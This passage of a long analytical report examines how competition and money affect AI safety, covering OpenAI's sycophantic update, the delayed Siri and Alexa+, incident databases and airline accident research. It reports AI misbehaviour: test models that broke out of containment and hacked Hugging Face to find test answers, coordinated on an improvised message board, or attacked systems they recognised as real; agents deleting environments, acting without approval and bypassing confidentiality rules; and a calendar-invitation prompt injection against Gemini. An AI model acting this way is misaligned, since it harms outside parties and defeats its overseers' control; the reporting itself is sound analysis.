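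OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause in detail. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several measures and adjusts the model to raise its scores. The update added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks the new measure, combined with other changes, weakened the effect of the main measure that had limited flattery.

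OpenAI had tested the update but had no specific test for flattery. The update did well on standard evaluations, and a small group of users liked it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the positive results and decided to launch.

That decision resembles Google's decision to launch Bard in 2023 despite employees' objections. The warnings at OpenAI were vaguer, but each company had heard from people who had used its product and thought something was wrong with it.

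OpenAI noticed the problem over the weekend, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours, so users had the old model back roughly four days after the update reached everyone. OpenAI promised to test for flattery before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics looked good, and it planned trials with volunteers.

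OpenAI's account doesn't mention a rival or a deadline. A New York Times investigation in November 2025 found that the update had won an internal comparison partly because users of that version were more likely to come back every day. This suggests that OpenAI cared more about choosing a version people would keep using than about releasing it by a certain date.

The behaviour broke OpenAI's own rules. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's specification for its models had a section against flattery, and that it was worrying that the company had deployed a model with such different goals. Meta's rules for chatbots, by contrast, explicitly allowed much of what the public objected to.

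The evidence of haste is better for OpenAI's other launches. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its safety tests of the original GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. OpenAI presented that model one day before Google's annual developer conference. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing new models from months to days, and people familiar with the testing blamed competition. A leader can evidently rush to stay ahead, much as Armstrong and colleagues' race model predicts when the gap is small.

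### Separating haste from choice

Companies seldom write down that they are cutting corners, so their motives are hard to establish. How long a company takes to fix a problem is another clue. A company usually wants to remove an accidental behaviour as soon as it finds out about it, but if the behaviour attracts users, the company has a reason to keep as much of it as it can.

| Launch | Company's own position on the behaviour | Time to the main fix |
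|---|---|---|
| Bing chatbot | Did not intend it | 10 days |
| AI Overviews | Did not intend it | 16 days |
| ChatGPT update | Broke its published rules | 4 days |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Blamed old instructions it had written | 16 hours |
| Meta's chatbots and minors | Its rules allowed some of it | About 5 months from the Reuters report to the announced withdrawal |
| Grok's sexualised images | Says its rules forbid it for real people | Incomplete after 11 months |

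Most of the problems that were fixed quickly were accidents, while the two that took longest to fix involved deliberate choices. The difficulty of the repairs explains part of the difference in speed. OpenAI could restore a previous version of its model, while xAI and X needed a filter that could recognise sexual edits of real people's photos among millions of requests. But xAI and X could have switched off the editing of people's photos until the filter worked. Canada's commissioner recommended a stronger version of that measure in June, and the companies argued instead of adopting it.

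Money also helped less with failures that came from deliberate choices than with accidental ones. Meta could afford to rebuild its entire AI group, and xAI was spending billions of dollars on data centres while its safety team reportedly had only a few people. To protect children from these products, each company needed an executive willing to accept a less popular chatbot, not new research.

Being behind may have made that harder. A company whose model is no better than its rivals' can still attract people by offering what the rivals refuse, and Meta's companions and Grok's "Spicy" mode both fit that description. In most race models, the follower instead saves time by skipping precautions. If the first explanation is right, a late entrant's products will be least safe where permissiveness is popular, and may be no less safe than its rivals' elsewhere. Grok's results in 2026 give this some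 support, since one version nearly matched Claude on dangerous virology questions while xAI got an F for current harms.

Leaders face the same temptation. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults who had verified their age, though OpenAI later postponed the feature. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model in August 2025, so many users complained that it restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Still, OpenAI made age checks a condition of its erotica feature, while xAI argued about safeguards only after releasing its "Spicy" mode.

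These failures all concern everyday use, though some did grave harm. None involved a model helping to build a weapon or escaping its developer's control. A company that is careless about sexual images may also be careless about biological weapons, but that has to be tested separately, because letting a model help with weapons attracts very few customers.

### Launches that attract no reports

A handful of scandals can't establish how often pressure leads to failure. Suppose, with invented figures, that companies make 100 hurried launches and 100 careful ones, and that five of each go badly enough to reach the news. Hurrying would then make no difference to the failure rate. But anyone who looked for signs of pressure in the ten scandals would find clear ones in the five hurried launches and probably some in the other five, since every company in this industry has rivals.

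Some hurried launches attract little attention. Microsoft quickly added a reasoning feature to Copilot, for instance, without a scandal on the scale of Bing's. Few journalists would write about a fast launch that worked, and no attorney general would demand the internal emails about it. The best evidence about motives therefore comes from leaks and lawsuits involving companies whose launches had already failed.

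Differences in visibility also distort the comparison. Grok posted its worst answers publicly on a social network, where millions of people could see them and researchers could count them. A private chatbot could give equally bad answers to thousands of people before anyone noticed a pattern. Meta's rules had been in use for an unknown period before Reuters obtained a copy. Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI and OpenAI also have very large audiences, and the same fault at a smaller company might never make the news.

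The cases are more useful for showing how failures happen than for ranking companies. They also add little support to the experiment on AI races, which found only weak evidence that falling behind made players less careful. Measuring the effect of falling behind would require records of uneventful launches as well as scandals, and companies publish very little about the uneventful ones.

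## Launches delayed until they worked

Apple and Amazon were under the same pressure to catch up as Meta and xAI, but both took more than two years to bring a new assistant from first demonstration to general release. These delays are well known because both companies had already shown the product. The public doesn't see a delay when the product was never announced, so cautious delays may be more common than they look.

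### Apple's false headlines

Apple delayed some AI features but released others in October 2024 as part of Apple Intelligence, including notification summaries. When several alerts from one app piled up, a small Apple model condensed them into a line or two. Summaries of news alerts appeared beside the news outlet's icon.

In November a summary of New York Times alerts read "Netanyahu arrested", when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister. In December a summary of BBC alerts falsely said that Luigi Mangione, accused of killing an American insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC complained. In January another summary named the winner of the world darts championship before the final was played.

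Apple at first promised only to label its summaries more clearly. It then suspended them for news and entertainment apps, a change that reached most iPhone owners on 27 January 2025, about six weeks after the BBC's complaint. By comparison, OpenAI took four days to withdraw its over-flattering update. Apple brought news summaries back in September 2025 as an option, with a warning that they might change a headline's meaning.

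Apple had trained the model itself, so it didn't inherit the fault from a licensed one. Any language model can easily drop a word like "warrant" when it condenses several short alerts into one line. Apple could have excluded news from the start, as it later did, and kept the rest of the feature.

### Why Apple held back the new Siri

Apple was more careful with Siri. In June 2024 it demonstrated a version that could search a person's messages and email and take actions in their apps. Daring Fireball's *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* (2025) works through one of Apple's examples, "When is Mom's flight landing?" Siri has to find the right email, ignore her earlier trips and check the flight's current status. If it gets any step wrong, she could wait at the airport for hours.

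On 7 March 2025 Apple said these features would take "longer than we thought". A week later Bloomberg reported that a Siri manager named Walker had told staff in a leaked meeting that the technology worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, 2025). Walker added that competitors "might have launched them in this state or worse".

Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, explained the delay more fully in a June 2025 interview for Ulanoff's *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence* (2025). Apple had a first design working before the 2024 demonstration and expected to release it by December, or by spring at the latest. It still wasn't good enough after months of work, so Apple moved to a second design. The second design was running inside the company but also fell short, and Federighi would not give a release date until it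 was ready. Apple's marketing chief, Greg Joswiak, said the earlier version had an error rate "that we felt was unacceptable", as quoted in *Craig Federighi confirms Apple’s first attempt at an AI Siri wasn’t good enough*.

Apple's explanation had changed somewhat by June 2026. In 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri's major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*, Mike Rockwell, who took over Siri in 2025, said that Apple had got a first version working but felt it didn't deliver "the vision", so his team tore Siri down and rebuilt it. Federighi had earlier told Ulanoff that the second design was not a fresh start, because the first made up about half of it. Apple may have changed its plans again once it had better models to build on, though neither executive said so.

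Apple may also have delayed the new Siri for security reasons. Willison had a hunch that Apple was worried about prompt injection, because the new Siri would combine access to private data, the ability to act, and exposure to messages from strangers. That would be the best safety argument for waiting, but Apple's public explanations are about quality.

Apple announced Apple Intelligence hastily, though it may have been cautious about releasing it. Daring Fireball argues that without the industry's "mania" for AI, Apple would have made the announcement a year later. Smith (2026) recalls in *Apple explains why the big Siri AI revamp took so long* that critics accused the company of demonstrating features that were only concepts. Federighi insisted that the software was real, according to heise online's *Apple software boss* (2025). Apple had also used the missing features to market the iPhone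 16, and The Keyword (2026) reports that it settled a lawsuit by buyers for $250 million. Apple therefore paid for promising features too early rather than for releasing them too early.

### Siri AI since its release

Apple previewed the rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, on 8 June 2026 and released it on 14 September, 27 months after the first demonstration. It was still a beta (test version), as Tsai (2026) notes in *Siri AI Ships (But Still Beta)*. Apple put some users on a waiting list, according to MacDailyNews' *Siri AI is live, and a lot of people are still waiting* (2026).

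The technology writer David Pogue tried 125 requests on the finished version of Siri and called it "a life changer". Six Colors' *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (2026) describes "a few failures", mostly where Siri could not connect to other apps. At the success rate Walker gave in 2025, 25 to 42 of these requests would have failed. Siri is therefore probably much more reliable now, although Pogue chose the requests and some may have been easier than the ones Apple tested.

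Users still found plenty of faults in the autumn. In *Siri Successes and Failures*, a blogger's log from October, podfeet (2026) reports that Siri sometimes refused to send a Telegram message that it had sent before. It also took five to ten seconds to pass on a command to open the garage door. Persaud (2026) writes in *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI* that Siri sometimes went silent after a question or answered from the iPhone when she was speaking to her watch. She thought Google's Gemini was better at choosing the right device.

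Most of these are failures to act, which are annoying but seldom harmful. In a more worrying example, a reader commenting on the MacDailyNews article described asking Siri for an address that a friend had texted, which Siri misunderstood as a request to text the friend. Siri asked before sending the message, so the reader could say no. A confirmation step like this doesn't make the model more accurate, but it stops some of its mistakes from affecting other people.

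The safeguards also make Siri less convenient. Siri sometimes told the blogger podfeet to unlock the phone before it would set a reminder, even though podfeet was wearing an unlocked Apple Watch. A tester counting completed tasks would mark that as a failure, even though someone worried about a stolen phone might welcome it.

### Alexa+

Amazon's delay began earlier, in September 2023, when it demonstrated a more conversational Alexa and promised a preview soon. ChatGPT had come out ten months before. In June 2024, Fortune reported that former employees thought the new assistant was far from ready and that its developers lacked data and chips. Amazon said their information was out of date. If the former employees were right, a product team can lack resources even at a company as wealthy as Amazon.

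In August 2024 Reuters reported that early versions of the new Alexa running on Amazon's own models sometimes took six or seven seconds to respond, and that Amazon planned to rely mainly on Anthropic's Claude instead. Bloomberg reported in October that the release had slipped to 2025 and that the new Alexa still had trouble with household tasks such as switching on lights.

The old Alexa was good at those jobs because it matched each request to one of a fixed set of commands. A language model has to write the correct instruction for the correct device, and may write a different one each time it gets the same request. It can understand a much wider range of requests, but it can fail at a simple one that the old system handled well. Siri AI's slowness with a garage door may have a similar cause.

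False answers were the other obstacle. Rohit Prasad, then head of Amazon's work on advanced AI, told the Financial Times in January 2025 that invented answers had to be "close to zero" before release. In February, The Washington Post reported that Amazon had postponed the release again because the assistant gave wrong answers in tests. Amazon announced Alexa+ that month, gave a limited number of users access at the end of March, and opened it to everyone in the United States in February 2026.

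The version of Alexa+ that early users received did not have an error rate close to zero. When Kevin Roose reviewed it for The New York Times in July 2025, it ignored an instruction to cancel an alarm. He also asked it to find the box grater recommended by Wirecutter, the newspaper's product-review site, and put it in his Amazon basket. Alexa+ named the wrong one, which Roose noticed before he bought it. Ordinary errors like these had reportedly delayed the launch.

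Amazon limited the early release of Alexa+. By the summer of 2025 it had more than a million users, a small fraction of the owners of the 600 million Alexa devices Amazon had sold. A limited release lets a company find faults in real homes before they reach everyone, so it can be a reasonable substitute for further delay. Amazon has since emphasised that people talk to Alexa+ more than they did to the old version, but that doesn't measure how often it is right.

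### Caution or inability

Apple and Amazon had large businesses to protect, so the risk to their reputations gave them a reason to wait. They may also have waited because they had nothing good enough to release. These explanations are hard to tell apart, because a company that delays a launch will say its standards are high in either case.

| | Apple's new Siri | Amazon's Alexa+ |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | June 2024 | September 2023 |
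| First use by the public | Summer 2026, as a test version | End of March 2025, by invitation |
| General release | September 2026 | February 2026, in the US |
| Time from demonstration to general release | 27 months | About 28 months |
| Outside technology | Google's Gemini | Anthropic's Claude, alongside Amazon's own models |

There is some good evidence that Apple delayed out of caution. It had working software in 2024 and was under pressure to release it. After the company's June 2025 conference, one analyst warned that "the end of the Siri runway is coming up fast" (Fortune, 2025). Apple accepted the embarrassment and waited another 15 months. Microsoft, by contrast, had released its Bing chatbot despite early warnings.

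However, Apple was not careful about accuracy everywhere. *Siri Gives Eagles 33 False Super Bowl Wins in Basic Knowledge Test* (MacRumors, January 2025) described a test in which the existing Siri named the winner of only 20 of 58 Super Bowls, or 34%. The new version Apple withheld two months later reportedly worked at least two-thirds of the time. The tasks differed, and a higher standard for the new Siri made sense because a wrong sports result does less damage than a wrong message to a colleague. But a company mainly worried about its reputation for accuracy would probably have fixed or restricted the old Siri too.

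The way Apple's delay ended suggests that Apple couldn't build a good enough assistant on its own. Siri AI came out eight months after Apple announced its agreement with Google. If Apple had only needed time to test a good assistant, it would not have needed another company's technology. Rockwell says the new models made the rebuilt Siri possible. Amazon's use of Claude is weaker evidence of the same problem, because Alexa+ also runs on Amazon's own models and had further delays after Amazon turned to Anthropic.

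Apple's delay was probably due to both caution and inability. Apple was cautious in not releasing an assistant that failed at least one time in five, but it then took another 18 months because it couldn't produce a better one sooner.

Internal records could test this. The most useful would show the success rate Apple required for release, recorded before the results came in, and the rates achieved by each version it rejected and the one it released. Setting a standard of 95% and keeping to it would be good evidence of caution. If Apple released Siri AI at 80%, it must have lowered its standard or decided that it could wait no longer. Researchers would also need to run rivals' assistants from early 2025 on the same tasks to check Walker's suggestion that they were no better.

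Apple's Siri AI has no "agent mode" for carrying out long tasks by itself, and Federighi called such functions "experimental" in June, according to RedShark News. *Apple’s AI agent may arrive too late as rivals race ahead* (Chawake, 2026) reports that Apple is now working on an agent. Apple can build on Gemini technology, and Google already sells agents of its own, so a lack of capable models is a weaker excuse for delay than it was in 2025. If Apple has an agent that completes its tasks well but holds it back because attackers can still hijack it, that would be much clearer evidence of caution than the Siri delay.

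### What the delays bought

The delays spared Apple's and Amazon's customers some errors, but some of those customers will have used a rival's assistant in the meantime. Suppose that the unfinished product would have harmed a share h of its users, that a rival's product harms a share r, and that a share s of the would-be users switch to the rival during the delay. The delay then reduces total harm if

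h > s × r.

If 30% of people switch to a rival, its product would have to be more than 3.3 times as harmful as the delayed one for the delay to increase harm. A delay therefore usually improves safety, even if rivals' products are no safer, because many people go without the new feature. The calculation leaves out the benefits people miss while they wait, which could matter to someone who can't easily use a touchscreen, for instance.

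Apple itself sent some of its users to a rival. From December 2024, when Siri couldn't answer a question, it could pass it to ChatGPT with the user's permission. Those users got a more capable system along with its mistakes. ChatGPT could not search their messages or control their apps through this arrangement, so the risk of false answers moved to OpenAI's product but the risk of wrong actions did not.

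Rivals' users did face that second kind of risk. In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), the security researchers Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair hid instructions in calendar invitations sent to a Gemini user. When the user asked Gemini about their schedule, it followed the instructions and could open the shutters or switch on the boiler in their home. The researchers told Google before publishing, and Google added defences. This was a demonstration rather than a real attack, but it is the danger Willison had in mind, and Apple's customers could not be exposed to it through a version of Siri that hadn't been released.

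Waiting also gave Apple a chance to learn from attacks like this one. It's unclear whether it did, because Apple hasn't published the success rate of prompt-injection attacks on Siri AI. Some of Siri's safety comes from doing less than its rivals. Federico Viticci of MacStories, whose review Tsai quotes, can't replace his other agents with Siri because it has no agent mode. The missing agent mode limits the damage a hijacked Siri could do, but this protection will shrink as Apple adds features.

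Apple kept selling iPhones and Amazon kept selling its other products while their assistants were unfinished, so neither depended on the new product for income. Race models mostly leave out this advantage. A start-up with only a chatbot to sell would find a two-year delay much harder to survive. But xAI's launches show that a company that can afford a delay won't necessarily choose one.

The delays did very little to reduce severe risk. Someone who wanted help with a weapon or a cyberattack in 2025 could already try Gemini or Claude without waiting for Apple or Amazon to put those models in an assistant.

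## Incident records and the test-environment breaches of summer 2026

The two widely used AI incident databases depend mostly on news reports, although they collect failures of every kind and so might seem a fairer way to compare companies than a handful of famous launches.

The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, accepts reports from the public of harm or near-harm involving AI systems. Editors check each report, file all reports of the same event under one incident number, and record which companies allegedly built and deployed the system.

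The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which is largely automatic. Software scans the world's news and groups articles that seem to describe the same event. A language model then summarises the event and classifies it as an incident, meaning it caused harm, or a hazard, meaning it could plausibly cause harm.

The AI Incident Database has a page for each company it names, so anyone can count a company's entries. But the count is weak evidence of how safe the company's products are.

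### Why raw counts mislead

In a hypothetical case, company A has a billion users and 40 recorded incidents, while company B has 100 million users and 10 incidents. A has four times as many incidents, but B has two and a half times as many per million users (0.1, compared with A's 0.04).

Even the rates could be wrong, because reporters don't hear about every failure. They might learn of half of B's failures if its chatbot posts its answers publicly, as Grok does, but only a tenth of A's, which happen in private chats. The true totals would then be 400 for A and 20 for B, or 0.4 and 0.2 per million, and A would be the worse of the two.

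Unequal disclosure also distorts the counts. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three intrusions by its models. At least two of the three victims had not noticed, so without the disclosure the databases might never have recorded the intrusions.

A database can also enter one event several times. In August 2026 Meta confirmed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems during a test. The AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* lists the breach as one incident with three reports. The OECD monitor has at least four entries for it, and two of them contradict each other. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* describes unauthorised changes to the victim's systems, while *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* reports no damage.

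Another entry, *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), combines Meta's breach with similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. A fourth, *Meta Fined for AI-Driven Harm to Children and AI Model Security Breach* (2026), combines Meta's breach with an unrelated court order for the company to pay $567 million. Dates can also mislead, as when the monitor filed *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) under 1 September, a month after Anthropic's disclosure.

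Incident databases are still useful for finding cases and seeing what kinds of failure occur. A comparison of companies is more informative when it examines one kind of failure that several of them had at about the same time.

### Four cases with two causes

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had entered outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models to break into simulated targets and reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

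These breaches are closer to the severe risks that safety frameworks cover, since the models attacked real systems that nobody had meant them to attack. They were not deployment failures, because no customer was using the models.

| Case | Outside organisations entered | Stated cause | How the company found out | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own test | Hugging Face, plus accounts at four other services | Models broke out through an unknown software flaw | Its own alert on 19 July, after Hugging Face had reported an intrusion | 21 July |
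| Anthropic's models in Irregular's tests | Three, unnamed | Irregular's test machines had internet access by mistake | Its own review, 23–24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI's models in Irregular's tests | One, unnamed | Same mistake | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta's model in Irregular's tests | One, unnamed | Same mistake | Irregular told it | 5 August |

OpenAI (2026) explained in July that its test gave the models no direct internet access but let them install software through an internal service. The models found a flaw in that service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test.

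OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, adds that the models had improvised a message board, although OpenAI meant them to work separately. They used it mostly to discuss tasks they couldn't do. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

In the other three cases, the models could reach the internet without breaking out because Irregular, a security-testing firm in Tel Aviv, had left its test environment connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, so Claude at first treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise.

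Irregular had also given a fictional target the same name as a real company's website. Anthropic and OpenAI both described a model attacking a real site for this reason, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported the same of Meta's model. Nobody has named the site. All three companies' models may have attacked the same site. If so, Irregular's mistake led to intrusions at three organisations rather than five, and database editors would have to decide whether to count the attacks on that site as one incident or several.

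News reports disagree about Irregular's role in the Hugging Face breach. Three attribute the breach to Irregular's tests: Frenkel's New York Times article *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026), and SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026). ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* (2026) goes further and links every incident disclosed by then to the firm's environment.

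These reports are almost certainly wrong about Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) states in its account of the Irregular case that the two breaches were separate, and in its August report it traces the Hugging Face breach to its own infrastructure. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* classifies the cases the same way. The confusion is understandable because OpenAI disclosed both breaches within two weeks and Irregular was involved in one of them.

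The two causes need different remedies. Irregular could fix its mistake by closing the connection, but that would not have stopped the models that broke out of OpenAI's environment.

In its own tests that July, Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access but didn't clearly explain how they could use it. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by a model from Anthropic.

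### How the companies found and followed up their cases

OpenAI missed early signs of the Hugging Face breach. In late May an internal team saw models using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. When the company opened a security incident on 5 July, the leaders handling it did not understand what those signs meant. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the models were online again.

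Hugging Face detected the intrusion, began containing it and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI says its own security alert came on 19 July and that it connected the alert to the intrusion the next day. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that OpenAI's staff realised only after Hugging Face's announcement that the models had escaped a second time. The accounts differ on what prompted the discovery, but in both, Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI did.

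OpenAI's follow-up was the most thorough of the three. It locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed some training and published a full technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety groups, published their own investigation the same day. OpenAI also faced more pressure to explain itself because its case was the most serious and Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) reports that Republican state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve its documents.

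Anthropic was the only one of the three to find its intrusions by searching old records. It began reviewing 141,006 test runs two days after OpenAI's disclosure and identified three incidents within a day. The earliest dated from April, so Anthropic's monitoring had missed them for up to three months. On 27 July the company notified Irregular and two of the three victims, but it could not reach the third at first.

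Anthropic later widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found four models that had reached the open internet, all in one partner's tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also identified two alignment problems. The models had explained away evidence that the systems were real, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

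The details support the later explanation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real, and attacked anyway. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic accepts that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

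Meta published the least. It learned of the breach from Irregular, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*, and confirmed it after The Information reported it. Willison (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson blaming "a misconfiguration by Irregular". The Information's source said the model had also changed the victim's internal systems, but Meta had not confirmed this when ComplexDiscovery reviewed the cases on 10 August.

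Meta promised "a full retrospective", but none seems to have appeared by early December. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether Muse Spark 1.1 recognised that its target was real, as Opus 4.7 did. Muse Spark 1.1 scored well on published safety tests, and a transcript of the breach would help show how informative those scores are when a model has reduced safeguards and a real target.

US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Meta a long list of questions on 7 August and asked for answers within a month. She wanted to know whether anyone had watched the tests live, when Meta first detected the activity, and whether any of its models had done something similar before.

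Meta released a stronger model, Muse Spark 1.2, and its first coding agent on the day it confirmed the breach. Anthropic, by contrast, temporarily stopped its cyber evaluations and some higher-risk training. Meta may also have changed its testing, but it has not described any changes in as much detail as Anthropic has.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were not monitoring their tests well enough to stop a model in time. Security expert Katie Moussouris was "taken aback" by how long they took to notice (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*).

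### How a shared supplier spread the problem

Hiring the same testing firm, Irregular, was enough for Meta to have the same failure as the leading labs, even without licensing or copying one of their models. Irregular has about 45 employees and has raised roughly $80 million, equal to about five hours of Meta's capital spending.

The AI Safety Index had even given Meta credit for outside testing, including Irregular's. Outside testers can find dangers that a developer misses, so hiring them is still good practice. But each also runs an environment from which a model could reach the internet, so the developer has to check that environment as carefully as its own.

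The missing precautions were inexpensive by these companies' standards. Anthropic says it and Irregular could have checked the internet connection before testing, monitored the runs live or reviewed the logs more thoroughly. Any of the three developers could have insisted on these checks. They apparently relied on Irregular to seal the environment, and Irregular didn't know it was unsealed.

Putting more staff on security in general didn't solve the problem either. In the spring Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. It later wrote that this effort had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". A well-funded company can still leave this kind of gap if nobody is responsible for checking the supplier.

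Irregular, the common supplier, also helped Meta discover its breach. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until Anthropic's review, which OpenAI's disclosure had prompted. Irregular then told OpenAI and Meta about their own cases. Meta therefore probably learned of its failure because two frontier labs had investigated theirs.

Fixes can spread in the same way. Irregular has cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new containment process, and it is writing guidance for other testers. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to keep those models offline by default, check the isolation before every evaluation and monitor the runs live. It also asks them to confirm that each task is solvable, since a model that can't reach its intended target may look for another one. If Irregular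 adopts these rules for all its clients, Meta will benefit even though it didn't write them.

The Next Web argues that the real danger was having one small firm between the major labs and their tests, and that the story "was never about the models". Relying on one firm did turn a single mistake into failures at three companies. Using more testers would make a repeat less likely, but it would also create more environments to configure correctly. The argument also understates the models' role, since Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company that it had identified as real.

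Anthropic and OpenAI had the same problem as Meta at the same supplier, and OpenAI had a more serious breach in its own environment, so the episode is not evidence that Meta failed because it entered AI late. Based on the little Meta has disclosed, it was no safer than the leaders in this respect, and not clearly less safe.

### AI agents inside Amazon, Microsoft and Meta

Large companies have also had trouble with agents they built for their own staff. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had interrupted one of the company's cloud services for 13 hours in December 2025. Engineers had let the agent make changes, and it had deleted and recreated the environment it was working on.

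Amazon disputed the explanation. It blamed an employee who had broader permissions than intended, and said any developer tool could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected a service for tracking cloud costs in one region in mainland China, and Amazon said it had received no customer enquiries about it. The company nevertheless began requiring a second person's review before staff could access live systems.

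Both explanations can be true. The agent chose a destructive action, and the permissions allowed it. But an incident database that followed the Financial Times' account would record an AI failure, while one that followed Amazon's would record a human error or might leave the case out.

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon had called engineers together after a series of outages on its shopping site, and that a briefing note had mentioned AI-assisted changes. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that AI-written code had caused none of them. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal page.

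Meta had a similar case that month. An employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer without the colleague's approval. The answer was wrong, and when an employee acted on it, engineers could for about two hours see company and user data they had no permission to see. Meta confirmed the incident but said nobody had mishandled user data. It also pointed out that a person could have given the same bad advice.

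Microsoft's best-documented case involved a product it sells. Early in 2026, a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot let it summarise emails marked confidential, although customers had set rules to prevent this. Microsoft fixed the fault and said the fault had not shown anyone information they weren't already allowed to see. That made it less serious than a leak to strangers, but Copilot still bypassed a restriction its customers relied on.

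Meta's consumer agent, also called Muse, had more worrying problems after its launch in September 2026. In October, researchers found public internet records containing more than 6,800 links to material that users had shared from Muse, according to International Business Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Under Fire After Researchers Uncover 6,800 Share Links* (2026). Some links exposed sensitive data. Meta paused the sharing feature.

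In November Reuters described more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees complained about the Muse agent. *'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026) recounts several of them. Muse added what looked like bank balances to a conversation about fishing weather, and one employee said it had booked a non-refundable stay without permission. Another was alarmed when it reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

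Reuters couldn't establish whether Muse was revealing other people's data or inventing it. A member of Meta's AI team told colleagues that built-in instructions pushed the agent to start conversations, and that it seemed to make up messages in response. Meta called the cases isolated and said many were invented, a problem it said it had fixed.

Muse did have access to Signal messages, however, and Reuters reproduced this with help from Signal's staff and the AI Now Institute, a research group. On Android phones, Muse could read messages as they appeared in notifications, and a Meta employee found that it had this permission by default. The same requests failed on an iPhone. Meta could have turned the permission off by default before launch, but this would have made the agent less helpful.

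## What other industries show about money, followers and safety

No one can test statistically whether wealth or late entry affects safety in advanced AI, because too few companies build it and they haven't done so for long enough. Researchers have run such tests on airlines, medical devices and rockets, where they could count thousands of products and launches and millions of flights.

### Airline profits and accidents

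Airlines spend money on safety through maintenance, training and newer aircraft, and passengers can't easily tell how much they spend. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compares the accident records of 35 US airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their operating margins, the share of revenue left after operating costs. The sample contains roughly 980 accidents, defined as events that caused a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to an aircraft.

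Rose modelled an airline's expected number of accidents in a year as

D × exp(βM + other factors),

where D is its number of departures and M is its margin in the previous year. The other factors include the length of its flights and its past experience. Using the previous year's margin matters because accidents are expensive, and this year's accident can't have reduced last year's profit.

The estimate of β was −0.97, which means that an airline with a margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) had about 7.4% fewer accidents. At the average rate for 1981–86, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

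This effect was small, and in the basic model it narrowly missed significance at the 5% level. It was larger and more precisely estimated when Rose compared each airline with itself over time. That comparison is better evidence that money matters, because good managers might make an airline both profitable and safe, but they can't easily explain why the same airline had more accidents after less profitable years.

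The effect also seems to depend on size. The ranges below cover Rose's different models. Incidents are hazardous events that did not become accidents.

| Airline size (departures a year) | Number of airlines | Change in accidents with a margin 7.6 points higher | Change in reported incidents with a margin 1 point higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (under 75,000) | 15 | 16–21% fewer | 4–8% fewer |
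| Medium | 14 | 3–14% fewer | 2–3% fewer |
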